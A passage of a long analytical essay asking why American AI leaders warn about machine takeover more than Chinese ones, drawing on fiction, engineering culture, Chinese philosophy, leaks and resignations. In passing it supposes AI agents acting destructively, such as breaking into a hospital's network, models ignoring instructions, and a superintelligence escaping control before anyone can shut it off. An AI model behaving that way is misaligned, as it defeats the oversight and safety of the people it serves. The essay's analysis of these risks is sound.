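Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to a test in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons and about frightening films with armed AI. People who had seen more of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and a reminder of popular culture strengthened that opposition among the biggest fans. People who already disliked killer robots may have been more likely to watch the films, which could explain the link between watching and opposition. The experiment shows that films can affect survey answers when people have just been reminded of them.

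*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on distant risks, though it did not involve fiction or the dangers of AI. Some participants used AI to simulate how a long-term risk might affect their own lives, while others read an ordinary description or did a placebo exercise. The simulation made the risks feel closer, but its effect on policy views varied. It moved attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the description and 0.67 compared with the placebo. For science funding, the figures were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant.

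On a bell curve, a shift of 0.67 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 75th percentile, while a shift of 0.10 would move them only to the 54th. The experimenters suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. If so, a novel might influence a teenager who has never thought about AI much more than a founder who has spent ten years building it. That favors Schneider's emphasis on childhood reading over explanations based on what executives read now.

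Nobody seems to have tried such an experiment with AI executives and novels. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four short passages, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario from "Situational Awareness", and a news article that served as the baseline. All four were nonfiction, but researchers could use the same design with a chapter of Banks or Liu.

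### Shared books and selective readers

The two elites also share much of their fiction. Zuckerberg's 2015 reading list included *The Three-Body Problem*, and Barack Obama asked to meet Liu in Beijing. *Against the dark forest* describes how Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the American crowdfunding site Kickstarter, applied Liu's theory to social media. Liu says Chinese science fiction is "100 percent imported from the West", and he learned from H. G. Wells as well as Clarke.

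Shared reading limits how much of the difference fiction can explain:

difference explained = effect of reading × difference in the share who have read it

As an invented example, suppose a frightening novel makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to worry about AI, a large effect for one book. If 90% of American executives and 50% of Chinese executives had read it, it would account for a 4-point gap in worry between the two groups (10 × 0.4). If 90% and 80% had read it, the gap would be 1 point. A whole tradition would need much stronger effects or very separate audiences to explain why warnings are common in one elite and rare in the other.

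People also take what they like from a story. Peter Thiel co-founded the data company Palantir, which is named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings* that mislead powerful men who think they can use them safely. Altman's favorable reference to *Her* similarly leaves out the ending, in which the machines abandon the people who love them. If executives choose stories to suit their plans, the stories reveal something about their tastes but don't explain the plans.

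Evidence about what someone read before forming firm views on AI would be more informative. Yudkowsky has said that a collection by Vernor Vinge, *True Names and Other Dangers*, set the course of his life when he was 16. That is strong evidence that science fiction influenced the founder of the rationalist community, and perhaps some AI executives through him. But the book at first made him want to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and he came to fear it years later.

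## Does an engineering-first or philosophical tradition make machine takeover seem less likely?

Engineers disagree about machine takeover in both countries, so an engineering background can't by itself explain why Chinese executives seldom warn about it. A habit of treating danger as a fault to fix is easier to find in Chinese work on AI safety, and that habit could make a sudden, irreversible disaster seem unlikely. Ancient Chinese philosophy is a weaker explanation, because Chinese thinkers have drawn both reassuring and alarming conclusions from it, and no leading Chinese AI founder seems to have cited it as a reason for calm.

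### The engineering state

In *Breakneck* (2025), the technology analyst Dan Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". Afra Wang's *Learn to Love Engineers* (2026) explains that many of the Communist Party's leaders trained as engineers and that the state's first impulse is to build, while America steers its cleverest people into work that blocks building. As a result, an American environmental study can take longer than an election cycle. When Dan Wang cycled through Guizhou, once among China's poorest provinces, he found mountain bridges and giant data centers. Each time his parents return to Kunming, they find the city cleaner and better. People who have lived through such changes have some reason to expect the next technology to improve their lives too.

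That contrast is mostly about railways, housing and factories. Applying it to machine takeover takes at least one further claim:

- Leaders who trained as engineers worry less about takeover than other leaders do.
- An engineering culture draws attention to what a technology can do now and away from where it might end.
- Engineers see danger as a fault to fix, so they expect to get another try.

*Breakneck* also has chapters on the one-child policy and zero-Covid, in which officials treated people like a construction project. In Afra Wang's reading, Dan Wang finds the same dehumanizing mindset in China's leadership and in the tech industry. That puts much of Silicon Valley on the engineering side of the contrast. The lawyerly side may explain American executives' proposals, such as licensing agencies and outside evaluators, better than it explains their fears.

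The one-child policy also shows that engineers don't always ignore distant dangers. Song Jian, a missile scientist, helped win support for it with computer projections of China's population a century ahead. Leaders with an engineering outlook took a frightening projection seriously when it came with equations and a policy they could carry out.

### Engineers who warn and engineers who don't

The ten executives compared earlier are a small test of the claim about training. Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and Yann LeCun have engineering degrees, and none of them warns about AI. Of the five who do, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk studied physics, Demis Hassabis studied computer science and neuroscience, Mustafa Suleyman studied philosophy and theology, and Sam Altman studied computer science at Stanford before dropping out.

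If the three engineering degrees had been distributed at random among the ten, there would have been a 1 in 12 chance that all three went to people who don't warn. This slightly supports the claim, but Huang's business gives him another reason to reject the warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who isn't among the ten, has a degree in computer engineering and is one of the most worried people in the field. Engineers, in the everyday sense of people who build technical systems, also run the American labs.

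The claim fits China less well, because the founders who say little about losing control of AI and the scientists who talk most openly about it both have technical backgrounds. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek studied electronic engineering, and most of the other founders trained in computer science or automation. Among the scientists, Zhang Bo's research group at Tsinghua studied AI and "intelligent control", and Zhou Bowen spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com.

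Zhang's case also shows how engineering can lead someone to worry about controlling machines. According to Logogram, he thinks machines can't become intelligent while obeying people completely, because they need some freedom and initiative. He has called for rigorous evaluations, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

Engineers also learn to multiply small failure rates by large numbers. Suppose an AI agent does something destructive in one task out of a million. A company that runs 5 million tasks a day should expect five such incidents daily. Someone who thinks this way may be more worried than a philosopher, at least about failures that have already begun to appear.

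### From the Third Wave to "AI+"

China's leaders saw new technology as a source of national wealth long before language models. On October 9, 1983, Premier Zhao Ziyang told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming, and cited the American futurist Alvin Toffler. Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) divided history into an agricultural wave, an industrial wave and an emerging third wave, in which new technologies would remake work, families and government. Zhao was especially interested in the idea that a poor country might skip part of the industrial stage.

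Toffler had lectured in Beijing that January. The first Chinese edition of his book came out in March, in a run of 3,000 copies for restricted circulation. By 1988 Chinese publishers had printed as many as a million. In a 1986 survey, 78.6% of college students said they had read it.

Party conservatives attacked the book in 1984, and the authorities banned it for a time. The conservatives objected that Toffler's theory of history competed with Marx's, not that he made technology sound too safe.

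Zhao's interest in futurism had practical results. In 1986 the leadership approved the 863 Program, a long-term plan for research in advanced technology with a projected budget of 10 billion yuan. Nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. When Toffler and his wife, Heidi, returned in 1988, they urged China to prioritize several technologies, including AI.

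This history is good evidence that official optimism about technology predates the AI race, but not that the optimism is distinctively Chinese, since it came partly from an American bestseller. Today's AI founders also can't have absorbed it directly, because Liang was born in 1985 and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot in the early 1990s. They grew up with that period's institutions, but so did people who came to fear AI. Zhang Bo served on the 863 Program's expert group for intelligent robots.

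The "industrial party" (工业党) is a more recent form of technological optimism. It is an online subculture with no party organization, whose members used Liu Cixin's novels to argue that backward nations are always in danger. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Industrial Party* describes its commentators as typically young men with backgrounds in science or engineering, who treat technological progress as the only measure of social progress or of a state's legitimacy. The name comes from Wang Xiaodong's essay *A Study of the Industrial Party and the Sentimental Party*, in which Wang sides with the scientists and technicians who make advanced fighter aircraft possible.

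The subculture has its own fiction, notably *The Morning Star of Lingao*, in which modern people travel back to the Ming dynasty and industrialize part of Hainan. A Sinica Podcast episode about the novel connects the movement's ideas with *Breakneck* and the Communist Party's slogan "new quality productive forces", and discusses why the movement's intellectuals are losing their innocence.

The Center for Strategic Translation lists the rationalist movement among the industrial party's closest American counterparts, based on how the groups are organized. In both countries, technically minded people gathered online to discuss how technology would change the future. The Americans around Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear a machine that nobody could control, while the industrial party came to fear falling behind other nations. A technical temperament is compatible with either fear, so the texts and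 leaders each group found probably mattered more.

Matt Sheehan has observed that Americans read every AI event as a sign of how close AGI is. He told Thompson that Xi Jinping, by contrast, sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries. China's main AI policy of recent years is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Thompson compares the American view to monotheism and the Chinese view to polytheism, in which AI is one of several large bets, alongside cars and energy.

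The difference could affect which dangers people notice. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, an official in charge of "AI plus health care" may ask who configured the network, while someone who expects AGI may ask what the next model will be able to break into. Both questions are reasonable, and Sheehan doesn't say that the Americans are wrong.

But Sheehan says AI is now by far the technology that Chinese leaders care about most, even under the "AI+" slogan. His account also describes officials better than it does the people who build the models. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, an end state in which AI could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

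### Safety at 45 degrees

Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", his rule that safety should improve as fast as capability, is the clearest example of an engineering approach to AI safety in China. It is a target for developers, and nothing makes it come true. The angle on Zhou's graph depends on a ratio:

tangent of the angle = gain in safety ÷ gain in capability

If capability rises by 20 points and safety by 10, the line has a slope of 0.5 and an angle of about 27 degrees. Zhou complains that the field has followed a similar line, with far more work going into capability than safety.

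The formula compares capability with safety, but nobody has a common unit for the two. A laboratory could raise a 27-degree angle to 45 degrees by doubling every score on its safety scale, without making anything safer. Equal progress also preserves an existing gap. A system that starts at 60 for capability and 20 for safety, and gains 30 on each, ends at 90 and 50, still 40 points apart.

Taken literally, the law requires capability to stall if safety research stalls. This is close to the limits on capability that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026. An engineer could therefore come to support a conditional pause without ever mentioning extinction.

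The paper that introduced the law also sorts safety methods into three layers, modeled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. Methods in the lowest layer, such as training a model on examples of good behavior, produce approximate alignment. Those in the middle layer let people inspect the system and intervene, and those in the top layer have the system reflect on its own actions and its understanding of human values. Logogram finds some of the sorting odd and notes that several of the methods, such as supervising systems more capable than people, are still research goals.

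Zhou has since called for a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI, meaning that developers should build safety in from the start. His laboratory's main attempt, a model called SafeWork-R1, learns from examples of step-by-step reasoning and then from rewards for answers that a computer can check. Logogram sees no obvious difference from the way other developers train leading models. Much of the related work is about checking AI-written code, reducing hallucinations and saving computing power. But the laboratory does some of China's best testing for dangerous capabilities.

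A commenter on Logogram's post found a similar emphasis in Chinese research more widely. In a database that groups papers by topic, only eight AI safety clusters had a Chinese share above 10%. The relevant ones covered attacks on models, hidden triggers, explainability, and safe reinforcement learning, which are mostly problems that researchers can study in existing systems. This was one person's quick search, and Western researchers work on the same problems, but the result fits the claim about attention.

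Chinese developers also apply the logic of fault-finding to open-weight models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they promote these models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use them for defense. That argument is good for flaws that users can patch but weaker for a model that turns out to be dangerous after publication, since nobody can recall the copies.

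The habit of fixing faults could make takeover seem less likely by leading engineers to assume they will get a second chance. In the earlier calculation of people's chance of eventually controlling a powerful AI, f was the chance that a failed attempt is fatal. Engineers learn from repairing bridges and software that f is usually close to zero. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo describes a simple response to a rogue AI, in which Beijing could pull the plug, black out the internet and round up those responsible. Her example depends on trust in state control as well as on engineering. It also assumes that someone notices the problem while the AI can still be shut off, which Nick Bostrom disputes.

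Engineers don't always make that assumption. People who design nuclear reactors and aircraft plan for failures that would be unacceptable even once. Deciding whether AI is more like a bridge or a reactor requires knowledge of AI, not just a general liking for engineering.

### Heaven, earth and intelligent machines

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, makes the most developed philosophical argument. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song gives three reasons why there has been less panic about existential risk in China than in the West.

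Most importantly, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above the rest of nature. Classical Chinese thinkers described a trinity of heaven, earth and man, in which people flourish by following nature's laws. Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal, and Daoist stories are full of immortals. On this view, people have always shared the world with beings more capable than themselves in some respects, and an intelligent machine could be one more. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends.

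Song's second reason is an acceptance of change, which she traces to the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*. She quotes its German translator Richard Wilhelm: "There is no situation without a way out." Her third reason is self-cultivation. All three traditions teach that a good society begins with individuals who examine and improve themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore respond to AI by asking what is wrong with people, and they doubt that anyone can build a moral machine without first becoming more ethical.

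Other writers support parts of the argument. In Gardels and Hui's *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, the philosopher Yuk Hui says that both the Greeks and the Chinese saw opposing forces in the world, but the Greeks saw them as contradictory and the Chinese saw them as harmonious, though he admits that this risks oversimplifying. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, says that Europeans made intelligence the mark of humanity, while Confucians chose *ren* (仁), which means both benevolence and humaneness. If kindness is what makes people human, they lose less status when machines become smarter.

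This plausibly explains why superintelligence might feel less insulting, but it doesn't follow that superintelligence is less dangerous. A hiker who believes that bears and people are equal parts of nature still has reason to avoid a hungry bear. The philosophy would give us reason to think takeover is less likely only if it helped predict how machines will behave or led people to build them differently.

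Song recognizes that the traditions can also justify restraint. She writes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for natural ways of life means that people should guide it and sometimes suppress it. Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties at the center of their ethics. Many Chinese philosophers are calm because they don't expect machines to surpass human intelligence, which has little to do with harmony. Song also says that a human-centered outlook is common in today's rapidly industrializing China, where the founders grew up.

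The old texts also support more than one view of technology. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses a labor-saving device because people who use machines acquire a "machine-heart" (机心), a scheming, calculating mind. The same book praises Cook Ding, who carves an ox effortlessly by following the gaps in its body. An excerpt from the essay collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, published by Big Think (2025), connects Cook Ding's skill with bottom-up machine learning. It adds that Buddhists were early adopters of printing and now use robot monks. But it warns that claims of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI can serve business and national interests.

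Living Chinese philosophers disagree just as much. According to Bertrand, Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thinks that giving AI human values may be a "suicidal mistake". Song's third theme offers one possible reason, since a machine that learned its values from people would also learn their faults. Liu Yongmou of Renmin University worries more about people becoming like machines than about machines becoming like people.

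A report on AI ethics from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the risk from artificial superintelligence as existential. It recommends ethical contracts between humans and robots instead of opposition between them. This resembles the friendly coexistence that Song describes, but the report doesn't treat coexistence as a reason to expect safety.

### Founders, and explanations that fit everything

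Among the founders who have discussed the danger, Yang Zhilin comes closest to Song's account. His view that problems are inevitable but solvable resembles the line from Wilhelm. Yet Yang took this view from David Deutsch, and when he says that people shouldn't let fear stop progress, he appeals to the future of human civilization, which is a human-centered reason for optimism.

Zhu Songchun, the director of an AGI research institute in Beijing, adapted a phrase from the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai to describe his own goal, which is to give machines a "heart" (为机器立心). The word for heart, 心, covers thinking and moral judgment as well as feeling. Zhu treats this heart as something to build, so the phrase is no reason to expect machines to be kind without that work.

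Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote about superhuman machines in a September blog post, parts of which Irene Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. He foresees either communism or a world like that of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the technology anyway. He fears that a few companies will control the best AI, and he especially distrusts Anthropic. Liu is only one researcher, but neither ancient philosophy nor confidence in engineering reassures him.

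Explanations based on national character can fit almost any outcome, so Chinese executives' calm about AI does not support them. *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (Dreyer 2026) argues that AI suits a Chinese civilization built on interlocking patterns, in which individuals belong to larger networks of thought. It traces these patterns to the written characters that emerged about 3,500 years ago. If Chinese executives had been terrified of AI, a similar essay could have argued that a civilization held together by its writing has the most to lose when machines take over the writing.

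Ancient traditions also change too slowly to explain recent changes of mind. Huang Tiejun's Confucian heritage did not change between 2023, when he signed the letter calling for a pause, and 2025, when he preferred faster work on defenses.

The philosophical explanation is testable only if it predicts differences among people in the same country. It would predict that founders who practice Buddhism or have studied the Confucian classics worry less about machine takeover than their colleagues in the same city and industry, and that Chinese-born researchers at American labs worry less than their colleagues born elsewhere. Song offers no such comparison.

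## Do Chinese and American AI leaders believe different things, or only say different things?

Like American leaders, the leaders of several Chinese AI companies expect AGI and expect AI to help build it. The clearest difference is about danger. American insiders discuss human extinction in private as well as in public, while the few unguarded Chinese remarks on record are mostly about progress, jobs and foreign rivals. So the two elites probably do believe different things about the danger, but nobody knows how large the difference is. The Chinese evidence covers only a handful of people, and no anonymous survey of AI executives seems to exist for either country.

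### Which evidence reveals belief

People are most likely to reveal what they believe when they have little to gain or lose by their answer. By that standard, the available kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it may reveal belief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaked or private remarks | The speaker didn't expect the public to hear them | The speaker may still have wanted to please the listeners, and someone may have forged or edited the leak |
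| 2 | Anonymous surveys | Nobody can trace an answer, and many people take part | Answers depend on the wording, and executives rarely take part |
| 3 | Statements to a home audience | The speaker isn't trying to impress foreigners | Officials, employers and customers are listening |
| 4 | Costly actions | People seldom pay much for a belief they don't hold | Different beliefs can justify the same cost |
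| 5 | Prepared speeches | They show what the speaker is willing to defend | Advisers, lawyers or officials may have edited them |

Which evidence is strongest depends on the question. A leak may reveal what one founder thinks, but a good survey would be better evidence about a whole elite. An action is also more informative when the person explains it. Someone who resigns from an AI company without comment may be tired or have a better offer, so a resignation is stronger evidence of belief when the person gives up money and states a reason.

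### Censorship and candor in China

Logogram suggests that people who understand China's political system generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with the Communist Party's guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat an assigned message whether or not they agree with it. But until the leadership has settled on a policy, experts have considerable freedom to comment on their own subjects, so what they choose to say then is some evidence of what they think. Their silence is weaker evidence, because they may be guessing where the limits are.

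Much of the effect comes from people who censor themselves before any official gets involved, like the editors who cut politics from Dario Amodei's essay when they translated it. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly. To estimate how many people were hiding their views, they then used a list experiment. One randomly chosen group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

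Measured this way, support for the Party was between 50% and 70%. Opinions about AI are much less sensitive than opinions about the Party, so people probably hide them less. Still, the result is a reason to distrust direct answers from China on anything related to politics.

Talking about the dangers of AI doesn't in itself seem to be forbidden in China. The minister of state security and the Party journal *Qiushi* both warned about them in the fall of 2026, and scientists such as Huang Tiejun had discussed them for years. Huang told Chinese audiences that AI is scary because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. He has long expected AGI around 2045, and has asked what will be left for humans to do.

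A Chinese executive who endorsed Amodei's slowdown would have taken a greater risk, because the foreign ministry had just criticized the proposal as fearmongering. Censorship therefore better explains why Chinese executives didn't join the American call in September than why they had rarely mentioned losing control of AI in the years before.

### Marketing and legal caution in America

American executives are under two opposing pressures. One is to make AI sound as powerful as possible. In Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the Associated Press noted that skeptics see companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

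Executives also face pressure to sound reasonable. One who publicly estimates the chance that the company's product will kill everyone gives regulators and opposing lawyers something to quote, and may frighten customers. Companies preparing to sell shares have a further reason to be careful, because American securities law restricts what they may say to promote themselves around the offering.

An American warning could therefore exaggerate or understate the speaker's fear. In China the pressures push mostly toward understatement, since an executive there has little commercial reason to exaggerate a fear of extinction. That would make a Chinese warning, when one occurs, more informative than an American one. Gizmodo made a similar argument about a DeepSeek researcher, whose worries it found slightly more substantive than Sam Altman's because the Chinese state regulates technology companies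 heavily.

Chen Deli, a researcher, represented DeepSeek at a government-organized conference in November 2025. It was the company's first public appearance in almost a year, according to TechCentral's *China’s DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI* (2025). Chen was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within 5 to 10 years and thought it might take over most remaining work within 20. This is a warning about AI risk only in a loose sense, because Chen was describing machines that do what their owners want. Still, it shows that a company as cautious about publicity as DeepSeek could send someone to a state event to make a gloomy forecast.

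### Liang Wenfeng and his investors

The best evidence of what Chinese AI leaders say in private is a leaked record of a four-hour online meeting that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, held with investors in May 2026. The Low Down, a newsletter about Asian technology, published some of the questions and answers in translation. Liang hasn't confirmed the recording, and Bloomberg hadn't verified the posts about it when Fortune (2026) ran Bloomberg's report in July.

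Some evidence suggests that the record is at least partly genuine. In June, before the leak, Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that Liang had repeatedly told investors the previous month that he was committed to AGI. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the leak he postponed signing agreements with new investors, partly because online reports about his comments had frustrated him, though a forgery might have frustrated him too. The minutes also contain remarks that a founder would be unlikely to prepare for the public. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

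The leaked answers contain a clear theory of how AGI will arrive. Liang thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after its initial training. Nobody has a working method yet, but once someone finds one, he expects research to speed up greatly and general intelligence to follow easily. DeepSeek therefore wants each new model to be useful to its own researchers first, so they can build the next one faster. Liang was "quite certain" that his company needed AI's help to build AGI, although the AI still worked only alongside people.

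This is recursive self-improvement with people still involved. Liang also saw no limit to scaling language models. When an investor asked whether AI could go beyond everything humans know, he said it could, at least within a certain range. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, helped by a move no human had seen before.

Another investor asked whether AGI would arrive gradually, without a critical point. Liang agreed but said that progress would be "non-linear". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model takes 12 months to build and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The second model takes 9.6 months, the fifth 4.9 and the tenth 1.6. Progress never jumps, but by the tenth model it is more than seven times as fast. Liang's gradual path could therefore lead to something much like I. J. Good's intelligence explosion,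 and his belief in gradual progress isn't a reason to expect AGI to arrive safely.

ChinaTalk's writers noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. That is evidence about Liang, but how strong is it? The test for warnings, used earlier to compare insiders with skeptical outsiders, also works for silence:

weight of silence = chance that a worried person stays silent ÷ chance that an unworried person stays silent

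Suppose that 80% of worried founders would avoid the subject in a meeting about money, and 98% of unworried founders would not think to raise it. The weight of silence is then 0.82 (80/98), so someone who was 50% confident that Liang was worried should lower that confidence only to about 45%. An anonymous survey with a direct question would be far more informative. If 10% of worried founders and 90% of unworried ones would tick "no serious concern", that answer would lower the same person's confidence from 50% to 10%.

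The closest American equivalent is the private emails in which Altman and Elon Musk planned OpenAI. The founders discussed the dangers of AI in them, which supports the view that the two elites differ in private as well. But Altman was writing to someone well known for fearing AI, while Liang was talking to investors. The emails are also a decade older than Liang's remarks, from before either company had much to sell.

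Liang backed his belief in AGI by supplying 40% of the 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised. His share was 20 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion based on Fortune's figure of $7 billion for the whole round. But the investment also kept him in control of the company, as Jiang and Chen point out, so belief in AGI may not have been his only reason for investing. And it doesn't show that he thinks AGI is safe, since Musk put money into OpenAI while warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

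### Do Chinese labs accept AGI but not superintelligence?

The LessWrong user jacquesthibs said in November that Chinese labs believe in AGI but have not absorbed the idea of superintelligence. If that is right, Chinese founders don't warn about a superintelligence escaping control because they don't expect one to exist, which would be a real difference in belief.

But executives can be calm about AI for different reasons. Someone's estimate of the danger depends on at least three judgments:

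chance of losing control = chance of AGI × chance that AGI leads to superintelligence × chance of losing control of a superintelligence

| Invented case | AGI | Superintelligence, given AGI | Loss of control, given superintelligence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried executive | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Executive who doubts superintelligence | 90% | 8% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Executive who doubts the danger | 90% | 80% | 2% | 1.4% |

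The second and third executives both expect AGI and would truthfully say so in an interview. They also have the same low estimate of the danger, and may sound alike in public. But different events would change their minds. The second would pay attention to a model that rapidly improved itself, and the third to a powerful model that ignored its instructions.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot fits the third row best. He expects models to evolve by themselves and exceed the limits of human ability, but thinks people can manage the risks. Liang is harder to place because his answers don't indicate the third number. He does expect AI to speed up its own development and go beyond existing human knowledge, which is close to superintelligence.

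Tang Jie of Zhipu fits the second row better because his definition of superintelligence is undemanding. A company could build a system that exceeds people in certain areas without believing that any machine will surpass them in nearly everything.

Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that some Chinese labs also talk on earnings calls about trying to "unleash" recursive self-improvement. He didn't name the labs, but usually only publicly traded companies hold such calls. Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and Alibaba are publicly traded, while DeepSeek is not. An earnings call is close to a prepared speech, and investors reward ambition, so the remarks are better evidence of what companies want to promise than of what their leaders expect.

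Tencent's Yao Shunyu was more specific at the AGI-Next conference in January. He said that a form of self-improvement was already under way, since Anthropic's Claude was writing most of the code for its own coding tool, but that the change was gradual. Yao had recently worked at OpenAI, so it isn't surprising that he knew the idea. His remark describes how AI develops and doesn't show whether the prospect worried him.

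Liang's answers also complicate Zilan Qian's finding that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging through robots and the physical world. Liang expects DeepSeek to work on robots eventually, because people need help with food, clothing and housing. But according to ChinaTalk, he considers world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He wants AI research to improve itself first and then solve robotics, which is the order many people in San Francisco expect.

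So jacquesthibs's judgment is too simple for the companies as a group. The leaders of DeepSeek and Moonshot accept much of the forecast that alarms Americans, but they have not said, in public or in the one leaked meeting, that such a system would probably resist control. They may have considered that argument and rejected it, as Yang seems to have done, or they may have given it little attention.

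### What a DeepSeek researcher fears

Liu Shengyu, who builds frontier models, wrote his September 13 blog post for a home audience. The post also offers a rare view of self-censorship. In the passage on communism that Zhang translated, Liu wrote that living standards would improve markedly, then broke off to say he was worried the post wouldn't get past the censors otherwise.

He became cautious when describing communism but was much less careful about AI. He wrote that he had to join the arms race because "everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves", by which he meant mainly that AI developers were destroying their own careers. He expects to stay employed as a kind of "mecha pilot", steering AI agents the way someone would operate a giant robot.

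Nobody seems to have punished Liu for the post. Five days later it was still on WeChat, and DeepSeek had neither supported it nor asked him to remove it. Outlets including the state-owned financial outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. This suggests that a Chinese researcher can publicly describe a frightening AI future, at least if he blames Americans for it. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The reaction to his post is therefore poor evidence of how officials would treat a researcher who said the same about DeepSeek.

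Liu's reasoning closely resembles an argument common at Anthropic, that rivals will build the technology anyway, so a trustworthy company should be at the frontier. But Liu fears domination by a few companies, so his remedy is to make powerful AI cheap and open. That would be reckless if the main danger were that nobody could control it.

One employee can't speak for DeepSeek's founder, and a viral post isn't representative of what Chinese researchers write. But Liu shows that people at a Chinese lab may be worried even if the lab doesn't issue American-style warnings.

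### Coxon, Hubinger and private fear in America

Five days before Liu published his post, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In one post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid.

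If he is right, American leaders are more worried than their public statements suggest. His evidence is secondhand, from people he didn't name. He also had little time to learn about Anthropic, having worked there for only four months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He must have spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so many of the people he heard may have been there.

He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, because employees have to stay six months before they own any and he left two months short of that. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but his posts accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, so they would be an odd way to promote it. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, so he was probably not writing out of bitterness.

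Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the reply in full. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. An employee who wanted to promote the company would be unlikely to volunteer these views shortly before a share sale.

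Hubinger's reply is strong evidence of his own belief and moderate evidence of what people around him believe. He wrote "we", which might mean Anthropic's leaders, its safety researchers or its staff in general. People who choose a career in alignment are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues in sales. The reply doesn't fully confirm what Coxon wrote, because Coxon was writing about the end of the decade and Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

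The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for extreme caution. On September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had been warning publicly about AI for years, so his answer suggests that his public and private views are close rather than revealing a hidden fear.

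According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. In a preference cascade, people who privately hold an opinion discover that others share it and start to say so. Public warnings can therefore multiply without anyone's beliefs changing. Later warnings are weaker evidence of what people believe than early ones, because once a warning is popular, people who don't believe it also have a reason to repeat it.

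Skeptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared his posts within 15 minutes. This shows that he planned the publicity, but it doesn't explain away the replies from people who still worked at the labs and had to face their managers the next day.

The American evidence is therefore better than the Chinese evidence at two levels. Several insiders have described their own beliefs under their own names, and some founders' old emails show what they wrote when they didn't expect a public audience. This evidence makes it unlikely that American risk talk is mostly marketing. It is less useful for estimating how many executives are worried, because Coxon named none and the people who confirmed his account were mostly researchers.

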